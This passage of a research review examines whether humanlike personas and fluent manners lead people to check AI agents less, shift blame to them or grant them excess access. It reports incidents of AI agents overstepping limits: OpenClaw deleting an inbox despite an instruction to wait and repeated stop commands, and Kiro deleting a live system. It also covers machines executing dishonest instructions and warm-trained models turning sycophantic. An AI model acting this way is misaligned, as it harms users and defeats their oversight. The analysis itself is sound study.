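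Finally, a user who thinks of Mia as conscientious might stop paying attention to its requests sooner. But approval fatigue sets in whatever people think of the agent, and by then they are paying so little attention that a persona can't reduce it much further. The persona could do more harm on the first day, when the user is still reading the requests and choosing the settings that Mia will keep for months.

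## Do people check a humanlike agent less and blame it more?

An agent's authority in practice depends partly on how carefully people check its work. A user who reads every draft Mia writes can catch a wrong address before it does harm, but one who only skims the drafts is close to letting Mia send email alone. If a name or job title makes people check less, it gives the agent more freedom without anyone changing a setting. The same could happen if people blame the agent, rather than themselves, for its mistakes.

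The most direct experiment on checking found that a humanlike label had no effect overall, but a sizeable one among managers whose companies already treat AI agents as staff. Findings on blame seem to conflict, mostly because studies have compared working with an AI to different alternatives.

### ALEX-3 and Alex

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance. Of these, 31% said their company's leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. About a week later, 857 of them took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check.

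Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. One group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same under all three labels.

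Wiles and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of planted errors a manager caught) and precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors). F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a manager can't score high by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious mistake.

Across all managers, accuracy was about 0.48 whichever label they saw, and the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on requests for further review or on who managers held responsible. Its effects appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the chart. The table shows estimates for this subgroup, calculated by adding each label's effect to the average for the AI-tool group.

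| Outcome | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for further review when this could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | about 0% |

Compared with the tool label, the AI-employee label lowered accuracy by 16% and raised requests for further review by 44%. Wiles and colleagues think the extra requests show managers relying on others to do the checking. That may be right, but asking was usually the sensible choice. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more, and most had probably caught fewer than half. In this subgroup, the AI-employee label made managers' decisions about further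 review fit their performance better.

Someone using an email assistant may have nobody to ask. If Mia's user misses a mistake in a draft, the next reader is often the client.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

A subgroup result is more convincing if the researchers chose the subgroup beforehand, because testing enough subgroups will usually turn up a difference by chance. Bedard registered the experiment three days before it began (*AI Framing and Review Behavior*, 2026). The public entry lists five kinds of outcome: error detection, requests for review and delegation, confidence, views on how companies should govern AI, and attitudes to AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts or the division of responsibility. Wiles and colleagues write that they preregistered the responsibility measure. The full analysis plan isn't public and may also cover the subgroup.

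There are still some reasons to take the result seriously. Managers answered the question about organisation charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answers. Wiles and colleagues also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of these splits produced the same pattern, although this also means that they looked at several splits. The gap between the subgroup and the other managers was clearest for review requests and fairly clear for accuracy. For responsibility, it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

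The subgroup is also small, with only about 60 managers per label if it made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey. And companies weren't randomly assigned to put AI agents on their charts. Those that did were larger and had managers who were more enthusiastic about AI, so the chart may not have caused the difference.

Popular accounts leave out much of this. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises an article by members of the research team at the firm's institute. It reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, those who saw AI framed as an employee found 18% fewer errors. But about 1,200 is the number who answered the survey, not the number in the experiment, and the summary doesn't mention that the drop appeared only in the subgroup. The 18% probably refers to recall, which fell by about 19% in the working paper, whereas the 16% refers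 to F1.

In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass explains that the differences were negligible overall, but also writes that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. On average, managers were practically as accurate when they thought an AI tool had done it. They did best with the human label only in the subgroup, which included so few managers that the human-label group's lead over the tool group could be chance.

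### Checking doesn't simply fall as perceived mind rises

Managers in the subgroup caught the fewest errors in ALEX-3's work. If seeing more mind made people check less, they should have caught the fewest in the work of the human called Alex, because people presumably see more mind in a human than in ALEX-3, and more in ALEX-3 than in an unnamed tool. Wiles and colleagues didn't measure perceived mind, so they can't say whether it played any part.

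The researchers suggest that the reason is accountability, because managers treat a tool's output as their own work, which they have to check, and an employee's output as someone else's. One manager told them that when the company's AI agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Kevin can't lose a bonus or a job over a mistake as a human employee can, so responsibility that people pass to Kevin may end up with nobody.

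This would explain why managers took less responsibility for ALEX-3's drafts than for a tool's. It would explain less clearly why they checked Alex's drafts at least as well as the tool's. The description called Alex a recent hire, so perhaps they assumed that a new employee needs watching. Managers who had AI agents at work may also have found those agents dependable and expected the same of ALEX-3.

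The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Six months without a serious failure is a reason to check an agent less, whatever its job title. Alex had also been there for six months, so time on the team can't explain everything, but the test would have been cleaner if the tool had the same history.

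The experiment came closer than most to measuring permission, because it asked managers to recommend how much authority an assistant like theirs should have. In the tool group, 43% would have let it make at least some decisions without a human. The figure was about 48% for ALEX-3, a difference from the tool group that could be chance, and 66% for Alex. The AI-employee label had the same effect whether or not the company's chart included AI agents.

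These were only recommendations, and nobody gave ALEX-3 access to a real budget. Still, the results suggest that authority and checking can change separately. Managers wanted to give Alex much more authority than the tool, but on average they checked Alex's work no less. In companies with AI agents on the org chart, the AI-employee label seems to have led managers to check less without persuading them that the AI deserved more authority. An AI has more authority in practice when its drafts go unchecked, so these managers may have given ALEX-3 more authority than they would have recommended.

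### Teammate, support or tool

*What's in a Name?* (2026, *Human Factors*) reports three studies that did measure perceived mind. In the first, 751 US employees who used AI at least once a week rated how far they saw it as a teammate, a support and a tool. The other two were experiments in which people read about a workplace AI described by one of these labels. One compared "teammate" with "support" and also applied both labels to a human. The other compared an AI "teammate" with an AI "tool".

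The researchers measured acceptance as how useful and easy to use people found the AI, whether they intended to use it, and whether they trusted its competence and concern for others. Employees who already considered their AI a teammate saw more mind in it and accepted it more. In the experiments, the "teammate" label also raised perceived mind. But when the researchers held perceived mind constant, the label was associated with lower scores on some measures of acceptance.

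Among people who saw the same amount of mind in the AI, those who had read the label "teammate" were less accepting on some measures than those who had read a different label. The researchers conclude that the "teammate" label may have hidden drawbacks. For instance, employees might find it presumptuous or take it as a hint about their own jobs.

People's prior opinions of AI could also explain this result. Since "teammate" raises perceived mind, a person who sees as much mind in a "tool" as someone else sees in a "teammate" probably thought more highly of AI to begin with. The comparison would then be between AI enthusiasts in the "tool" group and less enthusiastic people in the "teammate" group, and the "teammate" label would look harmful even if its only effect was to raise perceived mind.

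The studies show more clearly that calling an AI a teammate differs from getting people to see it as one. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues make a similar distinction. They asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI as either a teammate or a tool, and they link team cohesion to how people perceive the AI's role. This might be why the label "AI employee" mattered only in companies that already had AI agents on the org chart. Managers elsewhere may have read it as a figure of speech.

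None of these role studies recorded whether people checked the AI's work or gave it access to anything. A user could accept Mia as a teammate, meaning they find it useful and intend to keep using it, and still read every message before it goes out.

### Who gets the blame?

In one correlational study and two experiments on wrongdoing that involved AI, Joo (2024) found that people blame an AI more when they see more mind in it. This fits the link between agency and punishment in the 2007 mind survey. But *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* found that perceived mind explained little of the variation in moral judgements about the AIs it studied.

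People can blame an agent more without blaming its user less. If the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong client, the client might be furious with both the agent and the user. Whether users themselves feel less responsible matters more for permissions, because someone who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to limit what the agent can do.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people take more responsibility when they work with an AI than with a human colleague. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a bank loan team made up of either two humans or a human and an AI system. An audit then found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. Participants were not told which member had made the mistake.

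People divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the human (in all-human teams, for the participant or the first employee). In the last experiment, when people imagined being on the team themselves, they assigned themselves 56 points when working with an AI and 45 when working with a colleague. Observers similarly gave an employee called Jo 64 points when Jo worked with an AI and 55 when Jo worked with a colleague. The gap was about as large for a filing error that caused some overtime as for falsified financial records.

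People took 56 points themselves and gave Jo 64, which suggests some self-protection, but they protected themselves about as much with a human colleague. Dong and Bocian reported a more worrying result in 2024, according to Hüholt. When people judged decisions made jointly with an AI, they held the AI more responsible for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute their effect to autonomy. People thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human would, and in the second experiment this belief accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility shifted to the human. Perceived mind accounted for none of the shift in the fourth experiment. People rated the AI as having less of a mind than a colleague (3.6 versus about 4.8 out of 7), but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

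This seems to conflict with Joo, though the evidence against perceived mind is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured mind by averaging answers to four questions, about telling right from wrong, understanding feelings, remembering and planning. If agency and experience affect blame differently, the average could hide it. People also divided autonomy between the two team members, just as they divided responsibility, but rated mind for the partner alone. Similar question formats tend to produce similar answers. None of the four experiments measured both mind and autonomy, and the researchers didn't preregister any of them.

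Nyilasy and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean how much freedom an agent's role gives it to choose, which is partly a matter of permission, rather than a mental capacity. If they are right, widening an agent's permissions could change who gets the blame. A user who lets Mia only write drafts will probably feel responsible for whatever goes out. Once Mia can send messages on its own, the same user may feel that a bad one was Mia's decision, even though the user chose to give it that power.

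### Working alone, with a colleague or with an AI

People can also feel less in control while they are still doing the task. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense*, had people watch a circle grow and press a key to stop it. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. They did some rounds alone and others with Bobby, an artificial partner shown as a smiling emoji, which could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program that stepped in on up to 30% of rounds, and only when the circle was already large.

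After each round, people rated how much control they had felt, from 1 to 100. In the first experiment, with 123 people, ratings averaged 69 when people were alone and 63 when they were with Bobby. In the second, with 102 people, the averages were 72 and 62. The researchers analysed only rounds in which people had stopped the circle themselves, so the drop wasn't just people accurately reporting that Bobby had stopped it. When Bobby could watch but not act, people felt about as much control as they did alone.

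A less direct measure gave the opposite result. People judged the delay between stopping the circle and seeing it change colour to be shorter when Bobby could act. Psychologists often take a shorter perceived delay as a sign that people feel more strongly that they caused the outcome. The evidence for this difference was weaker, and psychologists disagree about what the measure captures.

Bobby's face and name made no detectable difference unless Bobby could act, which suggests that the ability to act matters more than humanlike cues. But the study had no plain version of Bobby for comparison, and the researchers had also given Bobby apparent feelings. They told Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, that Bobby would supposedly feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle. People who tend to anthropomorphise things did not feel less control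 than others, although this general tendency is only a rough guide to how much mind they saw in Bobby.

Earlier studies disagree about whether a partner must seem minded for people to feel less control. Le and colleagues cite an experiment by Ciardo and colleagues in which people felt less control when they worked with a robot but not with a mechanical pump. In *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, a thesis from Le's university, people felt less control with a partner whether they thought it was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Perhaps the results differ because a computer that can press the button seems more like a partner than a pump does.

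One study found that people feel less control with an AI, another found that they take more responsibility with one, and a third found that some managers take less responsibility. These findings disagree mostly because the studies made different comparisons.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Working with an artificial partner or alone | Felt control (1 to 100) | 63 v 69; 62 v 72 |
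| Nyilasy and colleagues | Working with an AI or a colleague | Responsibility people took themselves (0 to 100) | 48 v 41; 59 v 48; 56 v 45 |
| Wiles and colleagues | Supervising an AI employee or using an AI tool, in companies with AI agents on the chart | Responsibility managers took themselves | 42% v 51% |

Judging by the last of the loan experiments, a user who would accept all the blame for a mistake made alone might accept 56% of it after working with an AI and 45% after working with a colleague. Presenting the AI as an employee could reduce the user's share further, towards 45%.

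This reconciliation is rough, because felt control and responsibility aren't the same thing. It also doesn't fit every number, since the managers took more responsibility for Alex's work (57%) than for ALEX-3's. But they were supervising Alex, and a supervisor usually answers for what their staff do, while the people in the loan stories were equals. The managers also couldn't assign responsibility to Alex individually, only to themselves, their team, the AI system, the leadership or "other". Most of the responsibility that managers in the tool group assigned to the AI was assigned to the team in the human group.

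### Does sharing the blame make people delegate more?

If an agent can take some of the blame, people might hand it decisions they would rather not make. Hüholt's dissertation tests this in two experiments, run with Szech, on a real moral choice. Participants could give $5 to a charity that would provide a mosquito net for one child, or $7 to one that would provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, and those who delegated would never learn the result. Half of all participants could delegate to an AI, and the other half to another participant.

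Most of Hüholt's participants made the hard choice themselves, but they were more likely to delegate it to an AI than to a human. In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated to an AI and 7% to a human. In the second, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, 28% delegated to an AI and 18% to a human. Bigman and Gray's participants were judging what machines in general should do, rather than facing a choice themselves, which may explain the apparent conflict with their finding that people didn't want machines to make moral decisions.

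People who delegated felt less responsible than people who could have delegated but decided for themselves, and the gap was larger when the delegate was an AI. On a five-point scale, those who delegated to an AI rated their responsibility at 3.1, compared with 4.1 for those who kept the decision. With a human delegate, the ratings were 3.2 and 4.0. People chose whether to delegate, so the gap may reflect that those who felt less responsible from the start were more willing to do so.

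Better evidence comes from the second experiment, where the researchers told some people that the decision was hypothetical. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30%, but lowered delegation to a human from 21% to 16%. Hüholt argues that people want to escape the added responsibility of a real decision, and that delegating to an AI is a more respectable way to do so. It can look like consulting an expert, while passing a hard choice to another participant looks like avoidance.

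People's stated reasons partly fit this. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, though they knew nothing about how it worked. Only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a human. Hüholt sees the first answer as self-justification, but some people may have believed it. Only 27 people in that experiment delegated to a human, so the comparison between the two groups is unreliable.

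Hüholt measured perceived mind but did not vary it. The AI had no name, face or manner, and participants rated its mind only after they had chosen. When the available delegate was an AI, participants rated AI as slightly more able to feel (1.83 versus 1.70) and more able to make such decisions (2.81 versus 2.63 out of 5) if the decision was real than if it was hypothetical, but they did not rate its agency higher. When the delegate was human, real consequences did not reliably change any of these ratings.

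This suggests that the influence can also run in the other direction, and that people who want to be rid of a decision may persuade themselves that the AI has the qualities needed to make it. If that also happens with permissions, a survey could find that users who see more mind in Mia have given it more access, even if Mia's persona didn't affect their choice. Some might have let Mia send messages because they hated answering complaints, and concluded afterwards that Mia was good with people.

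Another of Hüholt's chapters reports two experiments, with 393 and 492 people, on whether people look into an AI's decision after it has been made. Participants saw what an AI had decided in a moral dilemma or a similar case of property damage, and could read an explanation at no cost. Most wanted to, but those who would have made the same decision as the AI asked for an explanation less often. People who skip the explanation because they agree with the answer may miss that the agent reached it for a bad reason and could get the next case wrong.

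Delegation becomes more troubling when the user gains from misconduct. In experiments that Köbis and colleagues published in 2025, people could earn more by having a machine misreport die rolls. They asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal or train it with examples than when they had to specify what it should report. They didn't always ask for more cheating from machines than from human agents, but the machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

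Köbis and colleagues found that vague instructions make dishonest delegation easier. They varied how people gave instructions and whether the agent was human, but not how much mind a machine seemed to have, so their results don't show whether a humanlike persona has the same effect. People often give email assistants vague instructions. If a user tells Mia to "get this invoice paid by Friday" and Mia can write to the client without approval, it might invent a late fee that the user never asked for. The user can then say that the fee was Mia's idea, and may find that easier to believe if Mia has always seemed to have a mind of its own.

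## Do fluent agents with strong personas get more access than their reliability warrants?

They might, but nobody seems to have shown it. A persona causes excess access only if it changes how people see the agent, this makes them trust it more, and the added trust leads them to permit more than its reliability warrants. There is good evidence that an agent can have a more appealing persona without doing more reliable work. The evidence that such a persona leads people to widen an agent's access is much weaker, and two well-known incidents of excess access can be explained without a persona effect.

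### When is access warranted?

A simple model makes "excess" more precise. Suppose each correct action is worth *B* to the user, each error causes a loss of *L*, and the agent's error rate is *p*. Without supervision, the average result per action is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*).

Suppose a good client reply from Mia, the email assistant, saves the user $2 of time, and a bad one costs $98 in apologies and discounts. The threshold error rate is 2/(2 + 98), or 2%, because one bad reply cancels the gains from 49 good ones. A user who believes Mia gets 1% of replies wrong expects to gain $1.00 per reply and lets it send them. If Mia actually gets 4% wrong, the user loses $2.00 per reply on average.

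Now suppose that an error costs only $8, perhaps because Mia is filing newsletters and the user can easily find a misplaced one. The threshold rises to 20%, and the same misjudgement does no harm. Overestimating an agent leads to excess access only when its real error rate is above the threshold but the user believes it is below. A persona that made Mia's error rate seem like 5% instead of 10% would not change a sensible user's decision about client replies, since both rates are above the threshold for that task.

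Checking also changes the threshold. Suppose the user glances at each reply, which takes 30 cents' worth of time and catches 75% of the errors before they cost anything. At a 4% error rate, this turns an average loss of $2.00 into an average gain of $0.64. If the share caught drops by 16%, from 75% to 63%, the gain shrinks to about $0.17.

| Cost of an error | Real error rate | Checking | Average result per action |
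|---|---|---|---|
| $98 | 1% | None | +$1.00 |
| $98 | 4% | None | −$2.00 |
| $98 | 4% | Catches 75% of errors | +$0.64 |
| $98 | 4% | Catches 63% of errors | +$0.17 |
| $8 | 4% | None | +$1.60 |

The 16% is the fall in accuracy that Wiles and colleagues found in their subgroup of managers. The share of errors those managers caught fell by about 19%, which would leave a gain of only $0.08. Once a check catches less than about 59% of the errors, the user loses money on average, even though nobody has changed a setting.

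The model compares access only with no access, so it doesn't identify the best arrangement. When errors cost $98, the same check would raise the average gain from an agent with a 1% error rate from $1.00 to about $1.44. But when errors cost $8 and the agent has a 4% error rate, the check would prevent about 24 cents of losses for 30 cents of effort. The model also assumes that errors happen one at a time and that the user knows roughly what they cost. Neither assumption holds when an agent deletes several hundred messages in a few minutes.

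### From persona to trust

Humanlike cues make an agent seem more human, but usually not by much. Reani and colleagues tested eight designs of an investment adviser, and the differences between them explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found it.

A machine can also seem more humanlike without seeming more competent, and perceived competence appears to be what earns trust. In the studies by Colombatto and colleagues and by Oudah and colleagues, people relied more on a machine that seemed able to think or plan. In the six-country experiment, humanlike cues didn't make the chatbot seem more competent.

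Fluent conversation seems more likely than a name to get an agent more access than its reliability warrants. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which Liao and Sundar found that people trusted misinformation more when a chatbot delivered it conversationally, even when it was "ridiculously wrong". The researchers think conversation weakens a common belief that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a chatbot's answers seem tailored because they address the exact question someone asked. The study measured trust in information, so it doesn't show that people would let a more conversational system do more.

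More capable models generally write better, so a user who trusts the more fluent of two assistants may well have chosen the more reliable one. But fluency is misleading when a company has made one assistant chattier without otherwise improving it.

### From trust to permission

Wheeler and colleagues found that trust was correlated with willingness to delegate, but only for hypothetical tasks. Among the programmers Salerno and colleagues studied, permissions depended mostly on scope and risk, but trust also affected how closely they monitored the agent. Trust may therefore reduce checking more than it broadens permissions. In the email example, less checking would mean catching 63% of errors instead of 75%.

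*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu et al., 2025) reports a user study in which people imagined training a personal assistant. According to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), 203 US adults set permissions for an assistant called MIRA in the year 2049. For each combination of data and app, they chose between always sharing, sharing but being asked next time, refusing but being asked next time, and never sharing. The same person might share their location with one app but not another, and few requests got near-unanimous answers.

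MIRA was the same for every participant, so the study can't show whether a different persona would have changed their answers. It does suggest that people's strong views about which data goes where could limit any such effect. A persona could matter most when a user is undecided, or when their estimate of the agent's error rate is already close to the threshold.

### Do warm models make more mistakes?

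A company can give Mia a name and a picture without changing the model or its error rate, but training the model to have a warm manner does change it and could affect how often it makes mistakes.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of training five language models, including GPT-4o, to be warm. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and trained each model on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

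The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models or kinds of question.) The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, about 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model.

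Standard tests would have missed much of this. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which scored 8.6 points lower on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

To test whether warmth itself raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The warm versions also wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced their average increase in error rate only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

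In an October follow-up, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disputed the explanation. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. A neutral version, trained on the replies with their tone unchanged, often got worse by at least as much as the warm version. For example, the neutral version of a Llama model fell from 39% to 25% on school mathematics problems, while the warm version scored 41%. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between the chatty, many-turn training conversations and the single questions in the tests.

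Both groups may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, and small models seem to lose skills more easily under any retraining. Their study also used almost ten times as many conversations, and it kept the original replies as the neutral ones but rewrote them to make the cold ones, which may have been better written as a result. The larger models in the earlier study largely kept their skills after cold training, which is hard to explain if retraining alone causes the loss.

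In the follow-up, Shi and colleagues built a second, smaller training set from tasks that resembled the tests. Training on it removed most of the losses, but all three warm models still scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise seems to believe. Models that learned to vary their tone with the task did better, with changes ranging from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

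Many companies would give Mia a persona by writing instructions for an existing model rather than retraining it. The effects of instructions are harder to predict, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that the losses were smaller and less consistent than with retraining. In the follow-up, asking for warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on factual questions from 73% to 62%. The same request raised a Llama model's score in mathematics from 39% to 65% but halved its score in medical reasoning.

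For permissions, the disputed causes matter less than the two studies' shared conclusion that a warm manner isn't evidence that a model is reliable and may go with a less reliable one. Across the four kinds of question in the first study, errors rose on average by 60% of their starting level. If the same happened to Mia, an error rate of 1.5% would become 2.4%, and an average gain of $0.50 per client reply would become a loss of $0.40. Extending the result from answering questions to sending emails is speculative, because neither study had a model take actions for anyone.

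### Experts who ignore instructions

A persona can also claim expertise. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests in which real users had given a chatbot a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and gave each task to eight models, with and without the role. They added the same explicit rules to both versions, such as to use no commas, write exactly eight sentences or end with a set phrase.

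The table shows what the role did to the largest model they tested from each company, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Following explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

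When given a role, most of the eight models gave deeper answers, but all eight followed the rules less well. In one case, a model given the role of data scientist warned that the standard fluid treatment for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury, which it missed without the role. The impression of expertise was therefore partly justified, but a user would have been wrong to infer from it that the model would also follow instructions better.

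The drop in rule-following is the best supported of these results, because a program checked each rule and longer answers didn't explain the drop. A language model judged the other qualities, although three people who scored a sample of the answers mostly agreed with it about depth and procedure. The models also tended to give more unsupported details, such as statistics without a source, when given a role, but apparently because they wrote more.

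Ji and colleagues didn't test agents with access to anything, and a rule against commas is very different from a rule against sending emails. But people who give an agent wide access often rely on this sort of instruction to limit what it does. If telling Mia to act as a seasoned executive assistant makes it write better letters but follow "only reply to colleagues" less reliably, the user has reason to grant it less access, even though it seems to deserve more.

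### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how the agent OpenClaw had deleted her email. She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026) reports that it deleted the whole inbox. The blogger Willison describes screenshots in which Yue told it to stop three times in three minutes while it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

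Yue blamed the size of the inbox. When a session contains more text than a model can handle at once, the software condenses the earlier part, and this time it lost her instruction to wait. She also said she "got overconfident" because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, she wrote that OpenClaw had "gained" her trust there.

Yue gave the agent wider access because she trusted it, but that trust came from its track record. She had a reasonable estimate of its error rate on one inbox and assumed it would hold for another, where the rate was much higher. Anyone could make the same mistake with a spam filter. She had even removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive.

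The agent also had more authority than its task required at that moment. The ability to delete was no use to Yue until she approved something, so any chance of error was reason enough to withhold it. She needed software that kept deletion locked until she agreed. Yan (2026) makes a similar point in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit.

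Perceived mind could have played some part, but the wording of the instruction is weak evidence of what Yue believed. People say "Confirm before acting" to colleagues, who would remember it, but typing an instruction is also the obvious way to control a program that takes instructions in words. Afterwards, OpenClaw apologised and wrote that it had saved a firm rule to get approval first, though a rule in the agent's memory is still only an instruction.

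### An agent that inherited its access

In Amazon's case, the user and the agent had even less of a relationship. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud business, AWS, let the coding agent Kiro change a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises Financial Times reporting that Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated such tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions, and did not require the second approval that such changes normally need.

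Amazon disputes much of this. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

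The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but both describe an agent with more access than it should have had. Kiro got that access from the engineer's account. Neither side says that anyone decided how much to let Kiro do based on their impression of it. A version of Kiro with no name and no conversational manner would have inherited the same permissions.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, include the Kiro outage among 695 reported failures of AI agents and chatbots. They conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo when something goes wrong depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model, so the same model doing the same task can fail harmlessly in one setup and badly in another. The collection can't show how often agents have excess access, because it contains only failures. An effect of persona would also be hard to detect,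 because incident reports rarely record even which actions needed approval.

### Why else would a persona and wide access go together?

Convenience is the most obvious reason for giving an agent broad access. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, notes that OpenClaw's website opens with the promise that the agent clears an inbox, sends emails and manages a calendar. It can't do these things without permission to delete and send, so anyone who wants the service has to grant that access, whatever they think of the agent.

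People also rely on the vendor's reputation, as some of the programmers did. If an agent's error rate falls from 4% to 1%, the user in the email example should give it more access, and it would be a mistake to attribute the increase to the agent's charm. Default settings and inherited permissions can also widen access without anyone making a decision about the agent.

These explanations make market data hard to interpret. Companies probably give the strongest personas to consumer assistants, which also promise the most convenience and ask for the broadest access. A survey could therefore find that people had granted friendly, well-spoken agents twice as many permissions, even if the persona had no effect.

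### Too little access for a plain agent

Users can also give an agent less access than its reliability warrants, a mistake that gets less attention. Suppose a plain "mail assistant" gets 1% of client replies wrong, but its user guesses 3% because its messages are curt and clumsy. The user therefore refuses to let it send replies, which wastes $1.00 of time per reply. At 20 replies a day, the user loses $20 that nobody will report as an incident.

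Liao and Sundar suggest that their result arose because friendly conversation weakens the belief that machines lack judgement. If they are right, a terse agent presumably leaves that belief intact, and the user may trust it too little for a job it does well. The evidence is mixed, though, because people in Scott-Sharoni's experiments often followed the robotic agent more than the humanlike one.

When errors are expensive, granting too little access usually costs less than granting too much. Refusing to let an agent reply costs at most the $2 that a good reply is worth, while a bad reply costs $98. When errors are cheap and reversible, granting too little access can cost more. A user who won't let an agent with a 4% error rate file newsletters gives up $1.60 per newsletter, on average, to avoid occasional $8 errors.

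Too little access may also last longer than too much. An agent with too much access will eventually make a visible mistake, and its user can respond. But a user who never lets an agent act can't learn whether it is reliable, unless they count how many of its drafts needed no correction.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that randomly assigned personas and compared the permissions people granted with the agent's known reliability. One planned study comes close. In *When Anthropomorphic Realism Backfires*, a paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems, Kim, D'Arcy and Straub (2026) argue that people are less likely to question whether an agent's requests are legitimate when it seems natural and easy to deal with. Their preregistered experiment would record whether people hand over login details, which is similar to granting permission and can give the agent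 full access to an account.

Kim and colleagues present a design and predictions but no results. The experiment also varies how quickly the agent responds and whether its request stresses authority and urgency. It doesn't vary persona or reliability, so even a clear result would leave the main question open.

A direct test would vary reliability as well as persona, which takes at least four groups. Half of the participants would use Mia, which has a warm manner and gives fluent explanations, and the other half would use a plain "mail assistant". Within each half, the agent would have made either 2 or 8 errors in its last 200 actions. Participants would earn 2 points for each correct reply and lose 98 for each bad one, so letting the agent send without review would gain points on average at the lower error rate and lose them at the higher one. Prewritten replies would keep the persona from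 affecting the agent's actual performance.

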